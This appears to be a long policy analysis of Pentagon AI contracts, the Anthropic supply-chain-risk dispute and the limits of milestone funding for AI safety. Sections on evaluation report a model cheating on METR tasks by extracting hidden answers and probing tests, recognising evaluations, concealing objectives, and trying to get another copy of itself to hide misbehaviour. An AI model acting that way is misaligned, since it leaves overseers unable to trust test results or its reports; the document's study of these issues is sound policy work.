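The government's account of the document changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing DoD first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. An official in DoD's research office then said there might have been a miscommunication and promised a full explanation, but stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the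 final version and the correct one would follow at some point.

The government may well have released the wrong file. Two drafts of the amendment could carry the same number, so the 6 February signature might belong to a text without the clause. OpenAI's denial is also unqualified, and publishing the real contract could easily disprove it. But neither OpenAI nor DoD had produced the correct version when The Intercept published its story. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government has redacted all of the section's text. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, although the lawsuit has no bearing on what the government's lawyer told it.

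Even by OpenAI's account, DoD proposed the clause, so the department was willing to use a contract deliverable to ask for a change in how a model behaves. It asked for this change in a separate military version. If OpenAI had to weaken the safeguards in the model that everyone uses, it might lose other customers or face lawsuits, but a version for one buyer confines most of the cost of complying to the military contract. A funder that wanted stronger safeguards could use the same approach, but the public would not benefit, because only the government would use the safer model.

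### How the dispute with Anthropic began

Anthropic had a head start over the other three companies because it had agreed to integrate its technology with that of Palantir, a data analytics company already approved for classified work. This let the military use Claude on systems that Anthropic's rivals had not reached. This account comes from the New York Times guide *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI*, as reposted in March 2026.

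On 3 January 2026, US forces used Claude through Palantir in an operation against Venezuela. Anthropic's executives reportedly expressed concern about this to Palantir, which told the government, according to *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth calls Claude a security risk*. Anthropic later denied objecting to the operation. The week after the operation, DoD launched a programme to try out leading AI models in combat, intelligence and management, and required AI companies to renegotiate their existing contracts. The department's new AI strategy, dated 9 January, emphasises rapid deployment (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy*).

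DoD wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to sign the follow-up deal for classified networks unless the contract prohibited two uses, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

In February, President Trump ordered federal employees to stop using Claude, and early in March, DoD formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the Syracuse Law Review's *When AI Ethics Collide with National Security*, Anthropic argues that Congress created this power to protect military systems from sabotage or infiltration by foreign adversaries. Anthropic is an American company, and nobody had alleged that it had ties to a hostile government. The company also pointed out that DoD was still using Claude while calling it a threat.

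The military found it hard to stop using Claude. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude to help identify targets in Iran despite the ban. Early that month, none of Anthropic's three competitors in the pilot was yet in use on classified systems, so dropping Claude immediately would have left the command without a substitute during a war.

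### The court cases

Anthropic went to court on 9 March. Associated Press' *AI company Anthropic sues Trump administration* (2026) reports that the company challenged both the designation and the president's order. According to Beck, an editor at the legal publication Lawfare, the complaint mainly argued that DoD had ignored the procedure set by Congress, that the government was punishing Anthropic for protected speech, and that the company had received no proper chance to respond. In a separate petition filed the same day, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation.

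Anthropic won one of the first rulings and lost another. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reports that a district judge found DoD's punitive measures probably unlawful and granted a preliminary injunction, which blocks an action while a case continues. But Anthropic lost an appeal to pause the designation. The Wall Street Journal concluded that the company would remain shut out of new contracts and DoD systems, according to TechYes' *Ai vs the pentagon killer robots mass surveillance and red lines* (2026), a digest of news coverage.

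Later in 2026, a federal judge overturned the designation, The Intercept reported. The ruling could not make DoD sign a contract with Anthropic, and by then the department had plenty of other suppliers.

### The companies that signed

OpenAI's deal for classified networks, which its chief executive Sam Altman called "definitely rushed", was reportedly completed on 27 February, at the height of the dispute with Anthropic. xAI and Google also reached agreements. On 1 May, DoD announced deals with a wider group of companies to put their technology on its classified networks. Tom's Hardware's *The Pentagon announces AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia* reported seven companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a July 2026 letter to DoD, Senator Elizabeth Warren listed eight, adding Oracle, and complained that the department had disclosed virtually nothing about the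 terms.

OpenAI and Google both said that they shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. What they accepted, as far as anyone outside can tell, was weaker wording:

| Company | Position on surveillance and weapons | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought contractual prohibitions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons | DoD refused |
| OpenAI | Says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions | Some limits refer to existing law, so they may forbid little that is legal |
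| Google | Reportedly agreed with DoD that the system "should not be used for" either purpose without appropriate human oversight | Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful decisions |

OpenAI published part of its agreement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*. One clause bars the use of its system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and another bars its use for domestic law enforcement except where the law permits it. OpenAI also relies on its own staff with security clearances, both engineers who will work with the government and safety researchers who will stay involved. The Intercept concluded that the wording allows any use the government considers legal.

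The surveillance clause at first covered only private information, which left out the large amount of personal data the government can buy from commercial brokers. OpenAI announced changes to the wording in early March. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman also said intelligence agencies could not use the models without a further modification to the contract.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticized Google's terms, saying that the company could not veto uses and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Reuters could not verify the reported contract wording, and neither Google's parent company nor DoD immediately commented on it. If the reported wording is accurate, Turner seems right, because stating what a system is intended for does not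 stop a customer from using it for something else.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The disagreement was about who decides whether the Pentagon can use a technology in ways that are legal but that the supplier thinks are wrong or unsafe. GovConWire, a trade publication, framed the question as whether contractors should be able to dictate how the Pentagon uses their technology in activities deemed legal.

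DoD has a reasonable case for making that decision itself. Elected officials answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how they use force, whereas an AI company answers mainly to its owners. A commander who depends on a model cannot stop during an operation to ask whether the supplier approves. If every supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would have to follow different rules for different software. A company could also tighten its limits after the military had come to rely on its software. Even Khlaaf, who has little trust in DoD's safeguards, told The Intercept that it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately the duty of states.

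Anthropic's argument rests partly on gaps in the law and partly on doubts about whether the technology works well enough. The trouble with data brokers shows that a government can lawfully do things many people would call mass surveillance, so "any lawful use" is less restrictive than it sounds. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' computer networks. The developer usually knows more about such failures than the customer, and a manufacturer can normally decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.

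DoD's strongest worry is that a supplier could interfere with operations, but Anthropic was asking for limits in a contract that nobody had yet signed. The department could read those limits and decline to sign. Its argument that it should decide on lawful use is therefore a good reason to prefer another supplier, but a much weaker reason to declare Anthropic a security risk. DoD could reply that a supplier willing to withhold its product in wartime is a risk, especially when the product is already in use. That would justify replacing Claude on military networks, but it hardly explains ordering civilian employees to stop using it.

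Contractual limits are also hard to enforce, because a company that sells a model for classified work may never learn how its customer uses it. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A ban on autonomous weapons would have meant little unless Anthropic could check that DoD was complying. The supplier in these contracts therefore needs information rights as much as the funder does.

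Legislation could settle the question for every supplier at once. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, says that contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI instead of laws. She doubts that this "regulation by contract" can govern surveillance or autonomous weapons well. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they can change it in private. In late April, Axios reported that Congress had stalled on military AI, though campaigners hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence policy bill.

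### A condition on payment for civilian purchases

The government has also begun to tie payment to what a model writes. In December 2025 OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which carries out an executive order against what the administration calls "woke AI". The memorandum applies when federal agencies buy large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The models must be ideologically neutral and truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. Agencies must write these requirements into their contracts and make compliance material to the company's eligibility for payment.

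Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance with a material term in order to be paid can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. If an agency paid $10 million for a model and a court found that the whole sum was lost through such a misrepresentation, the company could owe $30 million plus penalties. Under the executive order, a company must also pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the company failed to fix a violation.

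Unlike a milestone, this arrangement lets a company be paid on its assurance that the model complies, and penalises it later if it knew the assurance was false. This suits a product that changes after delivery, since a test passed in January may mean little after the company updates the model in June.

There is no agreed test of ideological neutrality. Neutrality would hardly qualify as a trigger for a performance-based payment under the FAR, because an official would have to rely heavily on judgement to verify it. The memorandum instead calls for companies to provide documents, such as their acceptable use rules and a summary of how the model works, and a way for users to report bad answers. A company facing triple damages under such a vague standard may well adjust its model to please whoever is in office. The executive order allows exceptions for national security systems, so these terms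 may not apply to the classified deals.

### Tranches and exclusion

No public evidence shows DoD withholding a milestone payment from any of the four companies to win a concession. DoD had little to withhold, since it had obligated only about $2 million to each. If it had let Anthropic's agreement expire, the company would have lost at most $198 million in revenue it had not been promised, and it would have saved the cost of the work.

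Exclusion threatened much more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that Anthropic said in its complaint that the government's actions had put its contracts with private firms in doubt and could jeopardise hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term. The claim is plausible, because a defence contractor that used Claude might drop it to protect its own position with DoD, and other customers might wonder what the government would do next. However, Anthropic had reason to stress its losses, since a court considering an injunction asks whether the harm would be irreparable.

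In the earlier inequality, V − K ≥ O, a tranche raises V, the value of staying. Exclusion lowers O, the value of the outside option, by making refusal more expensive. O counts only what changes if the company refuses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company expects $50 million in profit from the rest of its agreement and believes that dropping its limits would cost it $120 million in lost staff and customers.

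| If the company refuses | O | V − K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It loses the agreement and nothing else | 0 | −70 | Refuse |
| The government also excludes it, which costs it $300 million elsewhere | −300 | −70 | Accept |
| The same, but with an 80% chance that a court blocks the exclusion before it does harm | −60 | −70 | Refuse |

A milestone payment would have to be $70 million larger to persuade this company. The threat of exclusion achieves the same result without any payment, as long as the company expects the exclusion to stand. Anthropic may have refused because it expected to win in court, because it valued its limits very highly, or both.

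OpenAI's change of position is harder to explain. When OpenAI announced its first agreement in 2025, it said that every use must be consistent with its usage policies. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the safeguards on a DoD platform as "supporting all lawful uses". The recorded obligation barely changed between the two statements, so tranches are an unlikely cause. OpenAI's explanation is that the military needs strong AI models as threats grow. OpenAI also had a chance at classified work that Anthropic was about to lose, and it had seen DoD demand new terms from everyone in January. The documents released so far do not show which of these mattered most.

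The small prototype agreements gave DoD a choice of suppliers. It paid four companies to work on similar problems, so when it fell out with one, it had three possible replacements. NASA had used the same advantage to drop Rocketplane Kistler, but DoD used it against the company whose product it already relied on. The advantage was incomplete at first, as the continued use of Claude in Iran shows, but it grew as more companies reached the classified networks.

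Excluding companies in this way could eventually drive suppliers away, just as the risk of political termination may drive firms away from vaccine contracts. A company with many private customers might decide that no prototype agreement is worth the risk of a public fight with the government. DoD's May announcement shows no sign of this, since several large companies signed within two months of the designation. But they signed before a judge overturned the designation, and they may bargain harder now that they know a court can do so.

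## Limits of milestone funding for general-purpose AI

DoD committed so little money to its four AI agreements that they are a poor test of milestone funding. A larger contract with stricter milestones might have given the department more influence. The earlier cases suggest five conditions that help a funder, and the table shows how far each case met them.

| Case | Funder supplies much of the money | Funder is the main buyer | Someone can check success | The checker is independent | Funder can afford to stop |
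|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's cargo programme, 2007 | Partly, alongside investors | Yes, for station cargo | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| VaxGen's anthrax vaccine | Partly, through a separate contract | Yes | Yes, once the FDA had explained its standard | Yes, the FDA | Partly; it lost years |
| SIGA's smallpox drug | Yes | Yes | Yes, in animals | Yes, the FDA | Partly; it has one fallback |
| Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine | Yes | One of many | Yes | Yes, the FDA | Yes |
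| Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine | No | One of many | Yes | Yes, the FDA | Yes |
| Sentinel missile | Yes | Yes, the only one | Partly | No; DoD judges its own programme | No |
| DARPA's quantum programme | No; at most half of development costs | No | Yes, with hundreds of experts | Yes | Yes |
| Pentagon AI agreements | No | No | Only for narrow tasks | No, as far as the public terms show | Yes, one supplier at a time |

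These are judgements about eight cases, so they cannot show how much each condition matters. But the Sentinel case suggests money and buying power are not enough. DoD pays for the whole missile and is its only customer, yet it cannot credibly threaten to stop paying. The Pfizer and quantum cases suggest a funder can supply little of the money and still get results it can trust, as long as an independent party checks them. General-purpose AI is unusual because the funder lacks the money, the buying power and a reliable check.

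### Contract sums and company finances

When DoD signed its agreement with OpenAI in June 2025, the $200 million ceiling equalled 2% of the company's claimed annual recurring revenue of $10 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, so the same ceiling equalled only 0.4% of revenue.

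The next table uses quarterly revenue from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and Anthropic's computing commitments from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the comparison is rough.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Time needed to take in $200 million | 44 hours | 26 hours |
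| Time needed to take in the $2 million DoD obligated | 26 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Commitments to buy computing | About $750 billion by 2030 | More than $500 billion over a decade |

Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity once all of it is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. DoD's ceiling would cover about two days of those fees.

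Anthropic may not need the government's money, despite its large reported losses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. About $72 billion of this came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar instruments, which had risen in value along with the company. The operating loss was $693 million. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

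Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay based on usage. The Department of Defense is probably a minor customer, although its secret contracts could be larger than its public ones.

The department could offer much more. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis 2026) puts its portfolio for AI and autonomous systems at $13.4 billion in fiscal year 2026. If DoD spent a tenth of that on one agreement with OpenAI, the company would receive $1.34 billion, or nearly 3% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's executives would notice the loss of that sum, but they could run the company without it.

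A small developer with $20 million in annual revenue and three customers would accept many conditions to keep a $200 million agreement, which equals ten years of its revenue. But the most capable models come from companies that can commit hundreds of billions of dollars to computing. DoD therefore has the most leverage over developers whose models are probably the least dangerous. A small developer that succeeds may also attract private customers and leave, as many of the Department of Energy's first-phase winners did.

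### The cost of a one-month delay

Many safety conditions cost a company time. Suppose DoD makes its next payment only if a company holds back a new model for a month while outsiders test it. The company takes in $50 billion a year, or about $4.17 billion a month. Suppose also that the new model would raise revenue by 10% and that half of the extra revenue would be profit. The delay would then cost:

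$4.17 billion × 10% × 50% = $208 million

This $208 million is K in the inequality V − K ≥ O, which must hold for the company to comply. If the company expects $50 million in profit from the rest of its DoD agreement, V is $50 million. If it would lose nothing else by refusing, O is zero. V − K is then −$158 million, so the company refuses. It would refuse even if the full $200 million ceiling were profit.

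The answer depends heavily on how much the new model would earn. The other assumptions are unchanged in the table, and sums are in millions of dollars.

| Rise in revenue from the new model | K | V − K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | +29 | Accept |
| 2.4% | 50 | 0 | Indifferent |
| 10% | 208 | −158 | Refuse |
| 30% | 625 | −575 | Refuse |

The cost of delaying a model can vary widely, as OpenAI's recent releases show. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but were roughly flat over the next two months, largely because its next model, GPT-6.2, had a weak launch. Delaying GPT-6.2 for a month might have cost the company very little. But a company has to accept or refuse a delay condition before it knows how well the model will sell.

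The calculation leaves out two costs of waiting. Customers may switch to a rival during the month and never return, and the company may have to pay for computers it isn't fully using. Many of Anthropic's computing agreements require payment regardless of use. But a month of testing might also reveal a fault that would have cost the company more than the delay.

DoD could pay companies for the delay. An extra $158 million in profit, just over 1% of the department's AI and autonomy portfolio, would persuade the company in the example. But fully compensating four such companies for three releases a year would cost about $2.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the portfolio. Congress might well object to paying some of the world's most valuable companies to wait.

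Each company would lose less business from a delay if its rivals had to wait too, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. As Thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. A contract with one company cannot guarantee that its rivals will also slow down.

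Delaying only a separate government version, such as Anthropic's ClaudeGov, would cost the company very little, but it would not protect the public. Stronger safeguards in a military version would not protect the public either.

### Reputation and the threat of exclusion

An agreement with DoD may be worth more to a company than the payments it provides. Breaking Defense noted that OpenAI used its first award to launch a wider government business and clearly expected further contracts. Classified work may also reassure other customers who want a secure supplier. These benefits raise V, and losing them in a public dispute could be expensive.

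*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its fight with DoD could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies have good reason to list every possible risk in a prospectus, since investors may sue over one they left out.

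Anthropic's sales suggest that the harm to the company has been modest so far. DoD designated it a supply-chain risk in early March 2026, and its revenue then rose by more than 140% in the second quarter. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, but other buyers clearly did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's chief executive had said on 5 March that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of DoD contracts (Amodei, 2026).

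The legal threat has since grown. DoD had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the August ruling overturned the designation under only one of them. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm warned that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption.

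Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

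A company's decision whether to give in depends partly on its chance of winning in court. In the earlier example of exclusion, a company stood to lose $70 million if it gave in and $300 million if it refused and the exclusion survived. It should refuse only if it thinks there is at least a 77% chance that a court will block the exclusion. After the September ruling, a company's lawyers would find it harder to estimate a chance that high.

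DoD can also do without any one company. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since the dispute began, and would no longer depend on one provider. AI meets this condition better than the others. But DoD can replace a supplier only if another will accept its terms. If DoD required a month's delay and every leading company refused, the department would have to drop the requirement or go without the newest models.

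### A product with no single endpoint

Researchers running a vaccine trial choose in advance the result they will measure, called an endpoint, such as fewer infections among vaccinated volunteers, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. The same model may write software, summarise intelligence reports and answer questions about chemistry, and the funder can learn little about its performance on one task from a good result on another. Lugo and Davis add that a model's behaviour can vary with its inputs and operating conditions, so nobody can test it exhaustively.

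A vaccine that protects more people is a better vaccine, but a more capable AI model is not always what the funder wants. A model that finds more software flaws is more useful both to people repairing a network and to people attacking it, so a high score on a test of this ability might justify a payment or an extra safeguard.

A contract could combine many tests, but then the parties must decide how to add them up. Suppose a milestone consists of 20 independent tests, and an acceptable model has a 95% chance of passing each one. The chance that it passes all 20 is:

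0.95²⁰ = 36%

A contract that requires a model to pass every test would reject a good model about two times in three. If the contract instead requires a high average, strong results in programming could hide a serious failure in one important area.

The problem is much smaller if DoD buys a tool for a particular job. The Air Force could test software for scheduling refuelling flights by checking whether the schedules have clashes and how long the software takes to produce them. An agency can fund such tools by milestone even if the developer builds them on a general-purpose model. The agency will learn whether the tool does its job, but not whether the underlying model is safe in other uses.

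### One model, three scores

A June 2026 evaluation shows how much a general measure of ability can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently of their developers, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer in one task, and used its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests in another. METR's estimate depended on how it scored these attempts. The last column applies a hypothetical milestone of 40 hours, about a working week.

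| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 40-hour milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Missed |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Met |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – | Met |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A company could therefore earn or lose a tranche because of one scoring rule. A company paid for ability would want the cheating to count as success, while one that must add costly safeguards above 40 hours would want it to count as failure.

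The parties could agree on the rule before they sign, and METR's usual practice is a sensible choice, but they would still have to detect the cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so the contract would have to specify that wording too. Even then, the confidence interval under the usual rule is too wide to show whether the model had passed a 20-hour milestone.

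The test used to measure progress can also change during a contract. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. If a model's estimate was 10 hours on the old tasks and rose by 55% on the new ones, it would pass a 12-hour milestone without any further work by its developer.

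### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a vaccine, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. METR saw that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial situational awareness, meaning some understanding of its own circumstances, and that it reasoned about the evaluation environment. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

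Anthropic similarly told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

If faulty models can recognise a safety test and behave well during it, the funder would pay the same tranche for much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous fault, and a safe model always passes the test. If the test catches 90% of faulty models, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only 30% because faulty models often recognise it, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7%.

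METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A milestone that rewards a low number of incidents could increase this risk by giving the developer a reason to train away the visible signs of misbehaviour.

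METR thinks outsiders need deep access to a company's internal systems to judge a model's risks, and that testing the finished model before release is not enough. A funder could therefore pay for access instead of a test score. Officials can easily verify whether a company has opened its monitoring records to examiners, and the company would keep its payment even if the examiners found something alarming. The government would gain no control over the model, but it would have information it could use to prepare defences or decide what to buy.

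### Who does the checking

No AI regulator has the role that the FDA has for vaccines, and the existing evaluators work largely on the companies' terms. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve its post. METR said this review did not change its conclusions or tone, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on non-public information. It told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

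Evaluators are also short of staff and time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, limited capacity may lead METR to publish a measurement some time after a model's release, or not to measure the model at all. A payment that depended on METR's measurement might arrive months late through no fault of the developer.

More funding could solve much of this problem. DARPA built a team of several hundred experts to examine quantum companies, and DoD could fund something similar for AI. DoD could also write contracts that let the examiners report to the government without the developer's approval. Companies would probably accept confidential examination more readily than a delay, because it takes staff time but needn't hold up a product. Even a well-funded team would have to examine models that can detect when they are being tested.

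### Milestones that go out of date

AI models can improve faster than an agency can revise its milestones. When the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

Suppose DoD had signed a two-year agreement with OpenAI that month and offered a tranche for reaching 50% by the end of it, which would have looked ambitious at the time. By September 2026 the department would have owed money for progress that the company had made mainly to sell its models to other customers. The test would also have been of no use to the department for the remaining ten months, because the best models' scores were too close to perfect to distinguish them. Epoch corrected the problem set partway through, reducing it from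 50 problems to 43, so the parties would have had to renegotiate the milestone too. Because of the correction, the two scores are not strictly comparable, but it can't explain most of such a large rise.

Specialists have trouble forecasting such progress too. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, and puts the figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and had estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. The new figure is rough because few of the tests are still hard for the model.

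Shorter stages would help, because a funder could set new tests at the start of each one instead of fixing them two years ahead. DARPA's first quantum stage, for example, lasts six months. But renegotiating takes officials' time, and a company has less reason to accept conditions now if it doesn't know what it must do to earn the next payment. The parties could also agree to a moving target, such as beating the best public model by a set margin, but this would reward companies for racing each other, which a funder worried about safety might not want.

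### Use inside the company before delivery

A milestone gate usually comes when the firm delivers something, but an AI company can use a model long before that. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, which means making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, and some may never be released. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research can pull further ahead of its rivals, so it has a reason to keep the model to itself.

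GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have misbehaved inside OpenAI before its launch. In a post of 26 June 2026, METR credited OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployments with revealing incidents. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report for the launch, on 9 July. A funding condition checked at launch would have come too late to prevent the earlier misbehavior.

Internal use matters because a model may help build its successor, which a prototype missile does not do while it waits for a review. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. New models might also arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to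 CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A contract could set a checkpoint before a company uses a system internally. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies give selected officials a report on the system's abilities and safeguards at that point. The funder would learn the most at this stage, and a report need not delay the work. But outsiders would find it hard to verify when a company had started to use a model internally. A checkpoint that delayed internal use would also be among the most burdensome conditions a funder could set, because it would slow the company's own research as well as its sales.

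### Updates after a passed gate

An AI company may replace or retrain its model every few months, whereas a vaccine's formula stays the same after FDA approval unless the maker applies to change it. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI programme through DoD's rules for buying software to see whether the rules told officials what to do at each step. They found the guidance weak or absent on when to retrain a model, how to handle declining performance and how to trace which model and data produced a result. They studied only documents and a hypothetical case, so they can't show how often real programmes run into trouble. But their results suggest that if a supplier updates a model after it passes a milestone test, officials would have little guidance on whether to repeat the test.

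The official has three choices, none of them good:

- Keep the tested version. The evidence stays valid for that version, but the military uses an older model and may see its performance decline as conditions change.
- Test every update. If testing takes two months and a new version arrives every month, the tested version is always out of date.
- Accept updates without a new test. The evidence then describes a model that the military no longer uses.

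DoD has made the first two choices harder for itself. Its January 2026 AI strategy requires officials to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

A contract could require a full test only after a major change, such as a new round of training, and a short set of checks after smaller updates. This would work best for a version built for one agency, which the developer could freeze without delaying updates for its other customers. Freezing that version would also answer the government's worry that a developer could change the model it relies on. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court gave weight to the fact that the company could, in theory, push updates to the government's model.

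### What the buyer wants

Even a funder with strong leverage might not use it for safety. An agency that buys a model wants it to be useful and may regard delays and refusals as defects.

DoD's strategy directs the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military work, according to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. It also gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* called for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay".

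A funder with these aims would undermine them by setting a strict safety milestone. If outside testing took six weeks, DoD would miss its own 30-day deadline. The June memorandum might also discourage companies from asking for more time. According to Crowell & Moring, it directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. A company that repeatedly held back new models to test their safety might fit that description.

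The inequality also makes it easier for a government to get safeguards loosened than tightened, because a company can loosen them in a military version alone, while delaying or restricting the general model affects every sale. A government may therefore be able to use a contract to get a safeguard removed from one version but not to get one added to all of them. The exception is a company that cares about the safeguard itself. Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

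DoD shares some of the public's interests. Commanders do not want a model that cheats on its task and hides the evidence, and the Marine Corps has told its staff to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", so the department has its own reasons to pay for tests of honesty and reliability. The June memorandum also forbids unauthorized or unlawful surveillance of US citizens. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* contrasts this ban with the administration's earlier reluctance to adopt such restrictions. But the ban does not cover lawful surveillance, such as the use of data bought from brokers.

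A government could separate the buyer from the safety overseer. BARDA pays for vaccines, but the FDA decides whether they are safe enough to use, even though both belong to HHS. If DoD bought AI models and another body decided whether they had passed a safety milestone, DoD's wish for speed would have less effect on the verdict. This would make the verdict more trustworthy, but it would not give DoD more leverage, because the companies would still weigh each condition against what DoD was paying.

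## Proposals to attach conditions to government support for AI companies

Milestone payments are small compared with the revenue of the largest AI companies, so most recent proposals attach conditions to other things the government controls, such as eligibility for federal contracts or access to federal land. None includes a payment schedule, and some do not specify who would check the results.

| Proposal | What the government offers | What the company must show | Who checks | What the company loses if it fails |
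|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Eligibility for federal contracts | A completed test and a green light | Government testers | Federal contracts |
| Independent audit | Purchases, especially for health and defence | An audit at a set level of assurance | Accredited private auditors | The sale |
| Verified security | A commitment to buy | Protection against a set class of attacker | Independent auditors, perhaps under a joint board | The promised purchases |
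| Federal sites (January 2025, since revoked) | Leases for data centres | Clean power, security and help with testing models | The agencies offering the land | The lease |
| Warp Speed for AI | Research money and coordination | Progress on government tests | Not specified | Not specified |
| Safety tools | Research money or an advance purchase | A tool that works | Depends on the tool | Later payments or the order |

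### Reviews and audits before a purchase

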